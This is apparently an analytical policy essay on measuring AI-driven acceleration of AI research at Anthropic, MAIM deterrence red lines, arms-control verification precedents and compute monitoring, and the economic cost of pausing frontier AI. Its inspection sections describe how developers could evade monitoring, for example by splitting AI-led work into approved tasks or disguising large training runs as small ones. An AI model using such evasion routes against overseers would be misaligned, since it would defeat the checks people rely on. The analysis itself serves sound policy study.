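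Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. IT之家 reports that AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work and that none of the work was fully autonomous. AI's share of the work was therefore 0, 26 or over 90 percent, depending on whether the test is full autonomy, leadership or collaboration. Under MAIM's strict definition, Anthropic had not started to cross the threshold. But a rival that waited for full autonomy would have ignored the rise in AI-led work over those six months.

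The estimate is also less precise than it looks. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If Claude misjudges its own contribution, the error could affect the result at both stages. The estimate also doesn't measure how much each part of the research matters. AI might lead a quarter of the work while people still make the few decisions that determine whether a new model succeeds.

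### Fast research without full autonomy

Other measures track how fast research is going, whoever is leading it. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company will have met it when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

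Even a numerical threshold has proved hard to apply. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. Anthropic later stated in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

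METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's estimate of the pace of AI R&D as roughly twice what it was before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A foreign intelligence agency would have to make the same judgement with much less information than METR had.

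METR's findings also show how much AI can contribute to research before the research becomes autonomous. According to Globaia, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up in October 2026. The gain came mainly from AI helping researchers. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. All of this would count as AI-assisted research under MAIM's definition.

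Cotra estimates how much help the researchers must be getting. Overall progress comes from training compute and from software improvements that make better use of it. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve by more than double for overall progress to double. For example, if software normally supplies half of all progress:

Normal pace: 0.5 from compute + 0.5 from software = 1

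Doubled pace: 0.5 from compute + 1.5 from software = 2

Software improvement must therefore go three times as fast. If software normally supplies two-thirds of progress, it must go two and a half times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so faster thinking alone brings diminishing returns. In the simple model she uses, researchers' work and experimental compute matter equally, and the required increase in work is the square of the increase in software progress:

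2 × 2 = 4 times

3 × 3 = 9 times

She raises her guess to about 10 times for late 2026, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. That is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic staff informally report, though they may misjudge their own productivity.

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough to double overall progress, and disputes an earlier Anthropic estimate that implied roughly 40-fold. With estimates this far apart, a government that learned exactly how much AI was helping a rival's researchers would still not know how fast the rival was advancing.

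If Cotra is even roughly right, waiting for full autonomy is risky, because a country could gain a dangerous lead while people were still directing the research. METR (2026) raised a similar problem in its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, which it thought had overlooked the possibility that research would speed up substantially before full automation. A red line based on speed would give earlier warning, but any company that became much better at its ordinary work would then count as a threat.

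### Can an ambiguous line deter?

These measurements strengthen the critics' complaint that MAIM has no clear red line. A company can hand over more of its research to AI each month without building a new site or changing its customers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes similarly steady progress on a public test of whether AI can reproduce published research results. Models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had more or less mastered the test fifteen months later. When progress is this gradual, no single month is an obvious moment for a rival to act.

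Hendrycks and Khoja answer several critics. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain a decisive advantage, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. If they are right, a bid for dominance may not stand out from ordinary competition. Jason Ross Arnold stresses that states can see little of each other's AI work and that a sudden jump in capability could surprise them. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that a recursion might run its course in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond.

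Even if a project approaches the line gradually, the final stage could be sudden. The share of research done by AI could rise for a year without alarming anyone, and progress could then accelerate sharply once people were no longer needed. By the time a rival had enough reason to act, it would have too little time to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. If that proved wrong, states could use inspections to agree on earlier lines with a wider safety margin. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit by shutting down the US power grid. Laws also work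 with vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would mean too little to guide anyone. But they think states could start with an ambiguous line and refine it by telling each other how they would respond to particular developments. If talking failed, a limited act of sabotage could show that a rival had gone too far.

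MAIM's proponents are right that a threat can work without an exact boundary, but their examples are easier cases. A government knows when its power grid has failed and can respond afterwards, but MAIM requires it to recognise a dangerous project before the damage is done. Courts decide what "reasonable" means when people disagree, but no court could settle such a dispute between the United States and China. Countries don't need to attack foreign power grids to run their economies, so they can stay well away from that line without harming their economies. AI companies, however, have strong commercial reasons to automate as much of their research as they can, which brings them closer to MAIM's line every month.

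Dialogue could still narrow the disagreement. States might agree to treat a project as threatening once AI led more than half of its research, by a measure like Anthropic's. Companies would then have a reason to keep that share down. A company could split one AI-led project into ten smaller tasks and have an employee approve each, so that the same work counted as collaboration. To prevent this, inspectors would have to study how the research was actually done. METR did this at Anthropic with the company's consent, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competing developers.

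## Why does wide economic use make a technology harder to inspect?

A government that lets a rival inspect a widely used technology risks giving away secrets, because an inspector who checks one activity also sees others. The more widely the technology is used, the more each visit can reveal. Anthropic took a similar risk when it let METR study its research. Nuclear power is less widely used than AI, which helps explain why many countries accepted nuclear inspections and gives them a reason to resist AI inspections. But there is little historical evidence that wide civilian use alone blocks agreement, and AI companies may be able to prove some facts about their chips while keeping the rest secret.

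### How much inspectors must see, and what they learn

Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) gives the fullest version of this argument. In their theory, distinguishability determines how much outsiders need to see. Anyone can tell a battleship from a cargo ship at a distance, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones, so a limit on armed drones would require inspectors inside civilian factories. Integration determines how much harm those inspectors could do. They might learn the design of a power system that the factory sells commercially, or how quickly the country could build military drones in a war.

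The two properties combine in four ways. The last two columns of the table show how many historical episodes Vaynman and Volpe place in each combination, and how many of those episodes saw states reach any agreement.

| Technology | Predicted outcome | Episodes | With an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | Few obstacles to limits | 2 | 2 |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | Limits with little or no inspection | 16 | 16 |
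| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | Limits with intrusive inspection | 6 | 3 |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | A "dead zone" with almost no limits | 5 | 1 |

Wide use is a problem mainly when a limit can't work without inspectors. Ships are widely used for both military and commercial purposes, yet the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped battleships without any inspections. Warships were easy to identify by their large guns and heavy armour, and foreign intelligence services could watch the shipyards.

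### Does the historical record support the theory?

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapon technologies, from firearms to cyber weapons. They split some into periods because the technology had changed, which gave 29 episodes. To rate distinguishability, they asked whether military and civilian versions look different, follow different paths of development and appear in different places, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. They rated integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy, based on the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit. They weighed the answers to rate each technology high or low.

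By their own assessment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. But the counts are much better evidence for the effect of distinguishability than for that of integration. States reached some agreement in all 18 episodes where the military version was easy to recognise, although victors imposed three of those agreements on defeated countries. Where it was hard to recognise, states reached agreement in only 4 of 11 episodes. The effect of wide use appears only within those 11, where states reached agreement in 3 of the 6 episodes involving less widely used technologies and 1 of the 5 involving widely used ones.

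That small difference depends on a debatable classification. Chemical technology and modern biotechnology have identical ratings: both are hard to distinguish, with narrow military but wide civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology in the dead zone but leave chemical technology outside it, reasoning that chemical weapons had a narrow military role. If both count as narrow, and so fall outside the zone, there are 4 agreements in 7 episodes outside it and none in 4 inside, which strengthens the theory. If both count as wide, there are 2 in 5 outside and 2 in 6 inside, and the effect almost disappears.

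The theory therefore fits the record best when integration means military use. Wide civilian use didn't stop governments from agreeing to inspect chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI still looks hard to inspect, because it is spreading through armed forces as well as businesses. But the size of the AI industry alone doesn't show that governments would refuse inspections.

The two properties also often change together. As civilian use of space technology and drones widened, military and civilian versions became harder to tell apart, so neither case shows which change mattered more. Long-range rockets offer a cleaner test of distinguishability because they remained a narrow technology throughout. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States demanded inspections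 of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and left from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit missiles.

### How satellites became too sensitive to inspect

Vaynman and Volpe's most fully developed case is the failure to ban anti-satellite weapons. In the first decade of spaceflight, outsiders could usually tell what a satellite was for. Early spy satellites needed orbits over the poles so that the Earth's rotation would bring new territory beneath them. An American analyst reported in 1969 that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft from public information. Satellites also did only a few jobs, nearly all for governments.

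The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, had no inspection system. US officials trusted their own intelligence agencies to detect any serious violation. They also saw little reason for the Soviet Union to cheat, because ballistic missiles could deliver warheads more cheaply and effectively.

During the 1970s engineers built spacecraft that could manoeuvre towards one another and dock. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it could also be used to destroy it. Some people in the Soviet Union feared that the American Space Shuttle, a civilian vehicle, could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Over the same period, armed forces began to rely on satellites for navigation and targeting, and by the 1980s companies were using them in shipping and surveying.

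According to *ASAT Arms Control* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1985), the Soviet Union tested a satellite interceptor between 1968 and 1971 and again between 1976 and 1978. In March 1977, President Carter suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union both give up the chance to destroy observation satellites. Their delegations met three times, in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern early in 1979 and in Vienna that spring.

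The Soviet delegation wanted the treaty to cover the Shuttle. The Americans refused, saying they would never use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to check this. State Department historians list the dispute among the main obstacles to the talks, along with the technical definition of an anti-satellite capability.

The Americans had a similar worry about the Soviet interceptor. An assessment from the early 1980s, which the CIA has since released, described the weapon as fairly small and launched on an ordinary space booster. The United States didn't know how many the Soviet Union had made. Because American security depended on a small number of satellites, even a few hidden interceptors could have been dangerous.

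Inspections might have settled such doubts, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that they could expose sensitive information about American space systems and harm civilian activities in space. When talks resumed later in the decade, US officials stressed that on-site inspection was necessary but would not accept the risk to their own secrets. In the same years, the two superpowers agreed to intrusive inspections of their missiles, which suggests that the technology mattered, not just their political relationship.

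This account overstates the role of verification in the first round of failures. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, Vance thought an initial agreement might be possible at the coming summit, and the American side was proposing a one-year test ban. A State Department telegram of May 1979 reported that the talks were making progress and that the delegations had started a joint draft, but they still disagreed about self-defence. The Soviet side wanted permission to attack a satellite that had been used for a "hostile act", and the Americans opposed any such exception, according to another State Department telegram from Vienna.

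Military interests were also an obstacle. Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told Carter in a memorandum that Harold Brown, the US defence secretary, considered tests in space essential to a reliable American weapon. The Soviet Union already had a working interceptor, so a permanent test ban might have left the United States behind. The Vienna round ended in June 1979 with both sides needing to consult at home, and relations collapsed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December.

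Vaynman and Volpe also list a failed negotiation in 1981–82, but the United States declined to negotiate over the treaty that the Soviet Union proposed in 1981. In a White House memorandum, *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the Shuttle's performance might have prompted the offer. In his covering letter to the 1984 report (Reagan Library, 1984), President Reagan named three obstacles: verification, the variety of threats to American satellites, and the danger from Soviet satellites that could help target US forces. By 1987 his government was openly seeking its own anti-satellite weapon, as he explained in *The U.S. Anti-Satellite (ASAT) Program*.

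The difficulty of inspection was probably a decisive obstacle to a complete ban on owning anti-satellite weapons. It explains less about why narrower limits on tests and attacks failed, because other countries could observe those activities more easily. *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* shows that Carter's advisers considered banning tests in space while allowing research on the ground. Such a limit would have required much less access to either country's spacecraft.

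### Why many countries accepted nuclear inspections

Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military nuclear programmes as hard to distinguish on all four of their tests, although people who compare AI with nuclear technology often assume they were easy to tell apart. A 1963 US intelligence estimate described the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". American officials expected inspectors to need extensive access to nuclear plants, and the non-proliferation treaty eventually required states without nuclear weapons to admit inspectors.

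According to the theory, they consented because nuclear technology has narrow uses. It makes electricity, explosives and radioactive materials for medicine and research, usually at isolated sites. An inspector at an enrichment plant may learn valuable secrets about enrichment but little about the country's tanks or its car industry. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but raised no concern about military secrets outside the nuclear programme. They also thought inspections could help by reassuring Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

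The modest role of nuclear technology therefore made restraint easier, because countries gave up little income and inspectors saw few unrelated secrets. Economic importance and variety of use are separate, however. France depends heavily on nuclear electricity, but an inspector at a reactor learns nothing about the products that French factories make with it. In an AI data centre, the customers' work runs on the machines that the inspector has come to check.

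The superpowers struggled to agree on nuclear inspections even though the technology had narrow economic use. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and each visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors. The non-proliferation treaty avoided much of this difficulty because it did not open the superpowers' weapons plants to inspection. An AI agreement between the United States and China would have to open their own facilities, so the test-ban talks are the closer precedent.

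### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect any evidence of an AI system's military purpose to be buried in its code. Inspectors would need access to each system's inner workings, and governments would refuse because the same methods serve many other weapons and products. On this view, the problem would remain even if rivals wanted restraint and understood the technology well.

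They suggest limiting behaviour instead of capability. For example, an agreement could forbid a particular kind of cyberattack without restricting the models that might carry it out. Victims can observe an attack more easily than inspectors can find a forbidden program, but by then the harm has happened. Finding out afterwards may be tolerable for a minor attack, but it would be little help against a project if rivals fear its success would be permanent.

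Vaynman and Volpe's evidence does not support a word as strong as "insurmountable." AI was not among the 24 technologies, and the forecast rests on the five dead-zone episodes. They count one of these, motor vehicles, as strong support, although their results list no attempt to negotiate a limit. They also code semiconductors and high-performance computers as dead-zone technologies in their appendix but leave both out of the test, partly because governments had little to gain from jointly limiting them and including them would have exaggerated the theory's success.

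The forecast also concerns inspections of algorithms and military applications. Researchers have since paid more attention to monitoring the chips that train models. A government could agree to report how much computing it used without revealing its code. This would measure a project's size but not its purpose, so it would suit an agreement about large training runs better than a ban on military AI.

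The theory holds monitoring technology constant, so it can't show how much inspection might benefit from better instruments. In space, they may already help a good deal. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argues that countries can verify space treaties more easily now than in the 1960s, if they overcome the political obstacles.

### Declaring large training runs

Daley tests the idea on an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing and allow monitoring while it took place. Undeclared runs of that size would be illegal. The agreement would give each country warning of what the other was building, and so reduce the chance of a panicked response to a surprise, but it would not cap AI development.

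National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A technical body under joint control would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence. If the records didn't match the other evidence, the body could ask for a limited inspection.

Large training runs suit this kind of monitoring because the data centres are hard to hide and the chips come from few suppliers, which makes them easier to count. A run also takes long enough to leave evidence before the model is ready.

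Inspecting an AI training run could reveal much more than its size. Records of how a company connects and uses its chips might show how it organises its most valuable work. Records from a whole country could show how quickly the government could gather computing power in an emergency, where shortages would slow it, and which sites serve the armed forces or intelligence agencies. A rival could use that information to compete with the companies or choose targets for sabotage.

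Better analysis both eases and worsens this problem, because an AI system that can find an undeclared run in a mass of records can also find commercial and military secrets there. The inspected country also has to consider what future systems might extract from the records its rival keeps. If it hands over less data in response, the other country will have more doubts and ask for more access.

Domestic opponents of an agreement can exploit those doubts. During the test-ban debates, scientists knew that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Critics of a ban assumed this would be fairly easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of building the cavity and hiding the work. Measurements could narrow the disagreement, but politicians still had to decide how much risk to accept. With an AI agreement, they would face the same question about small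 or scattered training runs.

### Can a company prove compliance and keep its secrets?

Daley's main requirement is "filterability", meaning that inspectors should receive evidence of compliance without the secrets that surround it. The inspected country should also be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, because a promise to ignore everything else would not be enough.

Cryptography may provide part of the answer. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A simplified version for AI could have three steps:

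1. Each chip keeps a signed count of the operations it performs for a training run.
2. The company publishes a coded summary that hides the counts but would expose any later change to them.
3. The company proves mathematically that the hidden counts add up to less than the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and a company spreads one run across three sites:

4 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 9 × 10²⁵

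The inspectors learn that the run stayed below the threshold, but not the exact total, how the company divided the work or what the model is for.

The proof depends on the reported counts, so it can't reveal a chip that the company never reported. Inspectors would still need a reliable inventory. They would also need confidence that each chip's counter works and that the company has not disguised one large run as several small ones. Each of these checks could require more access to the hardware or the work.

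Even very limited answers can reveal more when combined. If a company reported every week whether a declared run was under way, its 52 answers over a year would show when each run began and ended. A rival could combine them with satellite images, electricity use and job advertisements to estimate when the next model would appear. Daley notes that researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the methods would protect a whole national system against a hostile government.

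He proposes holding joint trials before governments settle their negotiating positions. Chip makers, cloud companies, laboratories and independent scientists would test what each monitoring method can detect and what it reveals about the site being monitored. An international group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, and its methods later became part of the verification system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. That took two decades, which is far too slow for AI.

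Inspectors also need to act quickly while an agreement is in force, because they can't prevent a violation if they discover an illegal training run after the developer has finished and copied the model. Daley wants monitoring to continue throughout training, with a quick way to challenge suspicious activity and penalties agreed in advance. These measures would not persuade a country that expected a small lead to bring lasting dominance, because early warning would help its rival catch up or interfere.

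## What would it cost to pause or cap frontier AI?

The cost depends mainly on what the limit stops and for how long. Halting the construction of data centres would probably lower US GDP by less than 1 percent, unless it also set off a financial crisis. A single 90-day delay to the next generation of models would cost less than half a percent of GDP on most forecasts. Nobody can reliably estimate the cost of a five-year freeze, because forecasts of what better models would add to growth imply losses anywhere from under 1 percent of GDP to about 30 percent.

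### Four kinds of limit

People who talk about stopping AI may have any of four policies in mind.

| Policy | What stops | What continues | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off existing AI | All use of today's models | Work by older methods | Services that people already rely on |
| Halting the buildout | New data centres | Use of existing models, and research on existing chips | Construction, equipment orders and share values |
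| Freezing capability | Development of more capable models | Use of existing models, and building to serve more customers | The growth that better models would have brought |
| A short wait | The next generation, for a few months | Nearly everything else | The same growth, slightly later |

A cap above the level of today's models would cost little until developers reached it, and would then work like a freeze. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested one version of the short wait, lasting 60 to 90 days. The warning Tooze relayed, that halting the AI boom would bring down the US economy, is about the buildout.

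A freeze might even improve AI services at first. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that uses half its computing power for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. He assumes that the value of the services rises with the square root of the computing power behind them. If a pause moved all of it to customers, the value would change by this factor:

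√(1.00 ÷ 0.45) = 1.49

Any company that stopped training would have spare chips, which it could use to run its existing models for customers. By an illustrative estimate, customers would at first get about 50% more value from those models. They would lose out later, because the models would have kept improving without the pause.

In practice, the policies' effects overlap. Investors are paying for data centres partly because they expect better models, so a long freeze would also shrink the buildout. Halting the buildout would slow research, which needs more and more chips.

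The cost of switching off existing AI is the hardest of the four to estimate. Furman sees only small and debatable signs that AI has raised US productivity so far, which suggests the average loss would be modest. But a sudden shutdown would badly hurt companies that have already rebuilt their work around AI.

### Halting the buildout

Furman can run his simulation of the AI boom backwards to estimate what a halt would cost. He uses FRB/US, a 284-equation model of the US economy that Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasting since 1996. He assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending went on imports, so he estimates that the buildout itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026. Including the stock market boom, which led shareholders to spend more, brings the total to about 0.6 percent. Together, the buildout and the stock market boom lowered unemployment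 by about 0.3 percentage points in the simulation.

The model's responses are nearly symmetrical, so ending both booms would roughly undo these gains, but more quickly. Growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second. The IMF expects the US economy to grow by 2.3 percent in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). A halt at the start of that year would lower growth to about 1.8 percent, which is disappointing but far from a recession.

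The result is mild partly because foreign factories would lose most of the orders. The boom also reached an economy already at full employment with inflation above target, so the Federal Reserve could lower interest rates if demand from AI fell. Some of the investment that the boom displaced could then recover.

Other economists have reached similar conclusions. The research firm Capital Economics estimates that an AI pullback would take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026)). University of Hawaii economists think that without the boom the country would be growing more slowly but would not be in recession (UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026)). In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn writes that the direct effect on GDP would be close to zero if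 a dollar less of investment and a dollar less of imports have similar knock-on effects.

All of them are describing a market slowdown, however, and a government order could be harsher. Capital Economics expects a gradual adjustment because developers would finish the data centres they had already started, and because businesses and households would keep buying AI services. An order to stop work would remove the first cushion. Furman also subtracts only the spending above trend. If a government stopped all spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment, about 2.5 percent of GDP, and a quarter of that money had been going to American producers, the direct loss would roughly double:

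2.5 percent × 0.25 = about 0.6 percent of GDP

On the other hand, some of the loss may happen even if no limit is imposed. Capital Economics expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall in 2028. Ma (2026) reports in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* that the firm also expects the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to end 2027 about 17 percent below its October 2026 peak. A limit imposed after such a decline would end a smaller boom.

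### How a halt could become a crisis

A fall in share prices could do more damage than the lost construction work. EPI's *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, puts American households' shares at about $40 trillion and assumes that they cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar of share value they lose. Chinn cites a Bank of France estimate of 2.7 cents. In Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta consider falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500. Applying the two spending rates to falls of that size gives:

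| Fall in share prices | Wealth lost | Spending cut at 2 cents | Spending cut at 2.7 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | $10 trillion | $200 billion (0.6 percent of GDP) | $270 billion (0.8 percent) |
| 35 percent | $14 trillion | $280 billion (0.8 percent) | $378 billion (1.1 percent) |
| 50 percent | $20 trillion | $400 billion (1.2 percent) | $540 billion (1.6 percent) |

Mitra and Rapach estimate that household spending has become more sensitive to share prices over time. They call the resulting drops in consumption sizable by historical standards.

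Even so, a cap on frontier models would be unlikely to cause a 25 percent fall in the US stock market by itself. The seven companies that led the boom make up about a quarter of the market, so they would have to become worthless to cause a fall that large on their own. A cap would leave them with their advertising, software and existing AI services. The market would fall 25 percent only if investors also sold other companies' shares.

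EPI estimates that share wealth and AI investment together added close to 1 percent to GDP over a year, after rounding both up generously. Losing that support quickly could be nearly enough to cause a recession. But in its overview, EPI found little sign that debt would make the damage worse. It thought AI was more like the internet companies that collapsed in 2001 than the housing market in 2008, because companies were paying for most of their data centres out of profits. The 2001 collapse lost shareholders money, but the banks survived. In 2008, falling house prices left households unable to repay their mortgages, and the losses spread from one lender to the next.

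That reassurance relied on 2025 data and has weakened since. Georgieva (2026), the head of the IMF, writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds has risen from under 1 percent to 10 percent in two years. West (2026) told the US Senate that Morgan Stanley had projected that the big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash.

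With so much borrowed money involved, a cap could spread losses from one company to the next. Suppose an AI developer has signed a long contract for computing power and planned to pay for it with revenue from its next model. If a government forbids that model, the developer may be unable to pay. The company that owns the data centre then lacks the income to repay its loans, and its lenders lose money and lend more cautiously to everyone else. Georgieva also describes circular deals, in which cloud companies invest in AI developers that then spend the money on those same companies' data centres. If such a developer fails, the cloud company loses both an investment and a customer.

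In the worst scenario the IMF has modelled, AI or its profits disappoint, American investment falls, Asian exports suffer and share prices crash, which takes up to 1.3 percentage points off global growth in 2028. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the IMF doesn't present this as a forecast or say how likely it is. The IMF also thinks that an out-of-control AI program or a devastating cyberattack could destroy confidence in a similar way. Some risk of a crash would therefore remain even if governments imposed no limits on AI.

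The cost of a halt would depend heavily on how a government introduced it. Furman assumes that people form their expectations from past patterns, which suits a gradual slowdown better than a sudden ban without precedent. If the government announced the limit early, let developers finish existing sites and kept AI services running, his estimate would be a reasonable guide. An overnight ban would be closer to the IMF's scenario.

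### How much growth would better models bring?

A freeze would also give up growth that hasn't happened yet. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the economists Jessica and Jonathan Wachter work backwards from what technology companies spend to the gains those companies must expect. The five largest spenders invested $155 billion in 2022, and the Wachters project $2,452 billion for 2024 through 2027. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the 2022 spending just replaced this loss. The companies must therefore have owned:

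$155 billion ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of equipment

In their model, a company wants equipment in proportion to AI's productivity. If productivity rises by a factor of X, the companies will want X times as much equipment. Measured in multiples of the original $620 billion, they must buy an extra X − 1, replace a quarter of the old stock once, and replace a quarter of the new stock in each of the next three years:

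2,452 ÷ 620 = (X − 1) + 0.25 + 0.75X

X = (3.95 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = about 2.7

The spending makes sense only if AI becomes about 2.7 times as productive. Since the AI sector produced about 3 percent of US output before the boom, that increase would add roughly 5 percent to GDP.

The rest of the Wachters' range comes from their assumption that two more jumps of the same size, one in 2029 and one in 2030, each have a 50 percent chance of happening.

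| Scenario | Probability | AI productivity, multiple of pre-boom level | Extra GDP by 2030 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further jump | 25 percent | 2.7 | 5 percent | 0.8 points |
| One further jump | 50 percent | 7.2 | 20 percent | 2.8 points |
| Two further jumps | 25 percent | 19.5 | 58 percent | 8.3 points |

Freezing new models and halting data centre construction would put different parts of these gains at risk. The Wachters treat the first jump as an advance that happened before the spending began. If so, a freeze would leave most of that jump's 5 percent gain intact, provided companies could keep building data centres. It would threaten the later jumps, which are worth about 14 points in the middle scenario and 53 in the fastest. Halting construction would threaten the first 5 percent as well.

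These figures are only as reliable as the companies' expectations. The Wachters note that companies in a race may overspend, because each hopes to win most of the market and they can't all succeed. The 50 percent probabilities are even weaker evidence, because the Wachters chose them to represent maximum uncertainty.

Economists who start from workers' tasks expect much less. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6 percent of the work in the US economy within ten years, cutting its cost by about 14 percent:

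4.6 percent × 14 percent = about 0.6 percent

His published estimate is slightly higher, about 0.7 percent over the decade. It counts only gains in efficiency, not the added output from buying more equipment. That may be why EPI attributes to him a larger figure for productivity growth, about 0.15 points a year. Georgieva says AI could add around half a point a year to global growth over the next decade. EPI also cites Goldman Sachs, which expects 1.5 points a year but thinks about a third of that would replace growth from other technologies.

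Acemoglu's task-based calculation relies on studies of what models available in 2023 could do. Those models were much weaker than today's, so his figure is closer to the value of adopting them widely, which companies could keep doing during a freeze. Estimating the cost of a freeze requires knowing how many more tasks the next models would be able to do, and no one has measured that.

### The arithmetic of delay

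If frontier progress adds g percentage points to yearly growth, a delay of T years leaves GDP about g × T percent lower than it would otherwise be, until the economy makes up the loss. The table shows this loss for a 90-day wait (a quarter of a year) and a five-year freeze.

| Points added to yearly growth | 90-day wait | Five-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (Acemoglu, as EPI reports him) | 0.04 percent | 0.75 percent |
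| 0.5 (IMF) | 0.13 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 1.5 (Goldman Sachs) | 0.4 percent | 7.5 percent |
| 7.5 (the two further jumps) | 1.9 percent | about 30 percent |

The last figure is less than 5 × 7.5 percent because the simple formula overstates large losses. After five years of compound growth, the faster economy would be 1.075⁵ ≈ 1.44 times the size of the frozen one, so the frozen one would be about 30 percent smaller.

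The first three rows probably overstate the loss, because those forecasts include gains from wider use of existing models. If wider use accounted for half of the IMF's half-point forecast, frontier progress would add only a quarter point, and a five-year freeze would cost 1.25 percent instead of 2.5.

The total cost depends on both the size of the annual loss and how long it lasts. At the IMF's rate, a 90-day wait would cost the United States about $42 billion a year. If the economy took ten years to catch up, the total could reach $420 billion, a little over 1 percent of one year's GDP. If developers caught up within a year, the cost would be close to zero.

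Companies could plausibly catch up after a pause if they kept adding chips during it. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples in a year. A company that paused for a year could follow its original research schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and could use some of the rest to move faster. A pause that also stopped companies from adding chips would remove this advantage.

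Repeated waits cost more than a single one. Suppose a new generation of models normally takes six months, and a rule adds three months to each. Developers would then progress at two-thirds of their former pace. After five years, they would have completed six or seven generations instead of ten and would be 20 months behind. At Goldman's rate:

1.5 points × 20 ÷ 12 = 2.5 percent of GDP

So a rule described as a 90-day wait could cost six or seven times as much as a single 90-day delay. Developers could reduce the loss by using each wait for other work, such as testing or preparing data.

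### Weighing delay against catastrophe

Those sums include only the costs of a delay. Several economists have also modelled what a delay might prevent, and each economist's conclusion depends heavily on one assumption.

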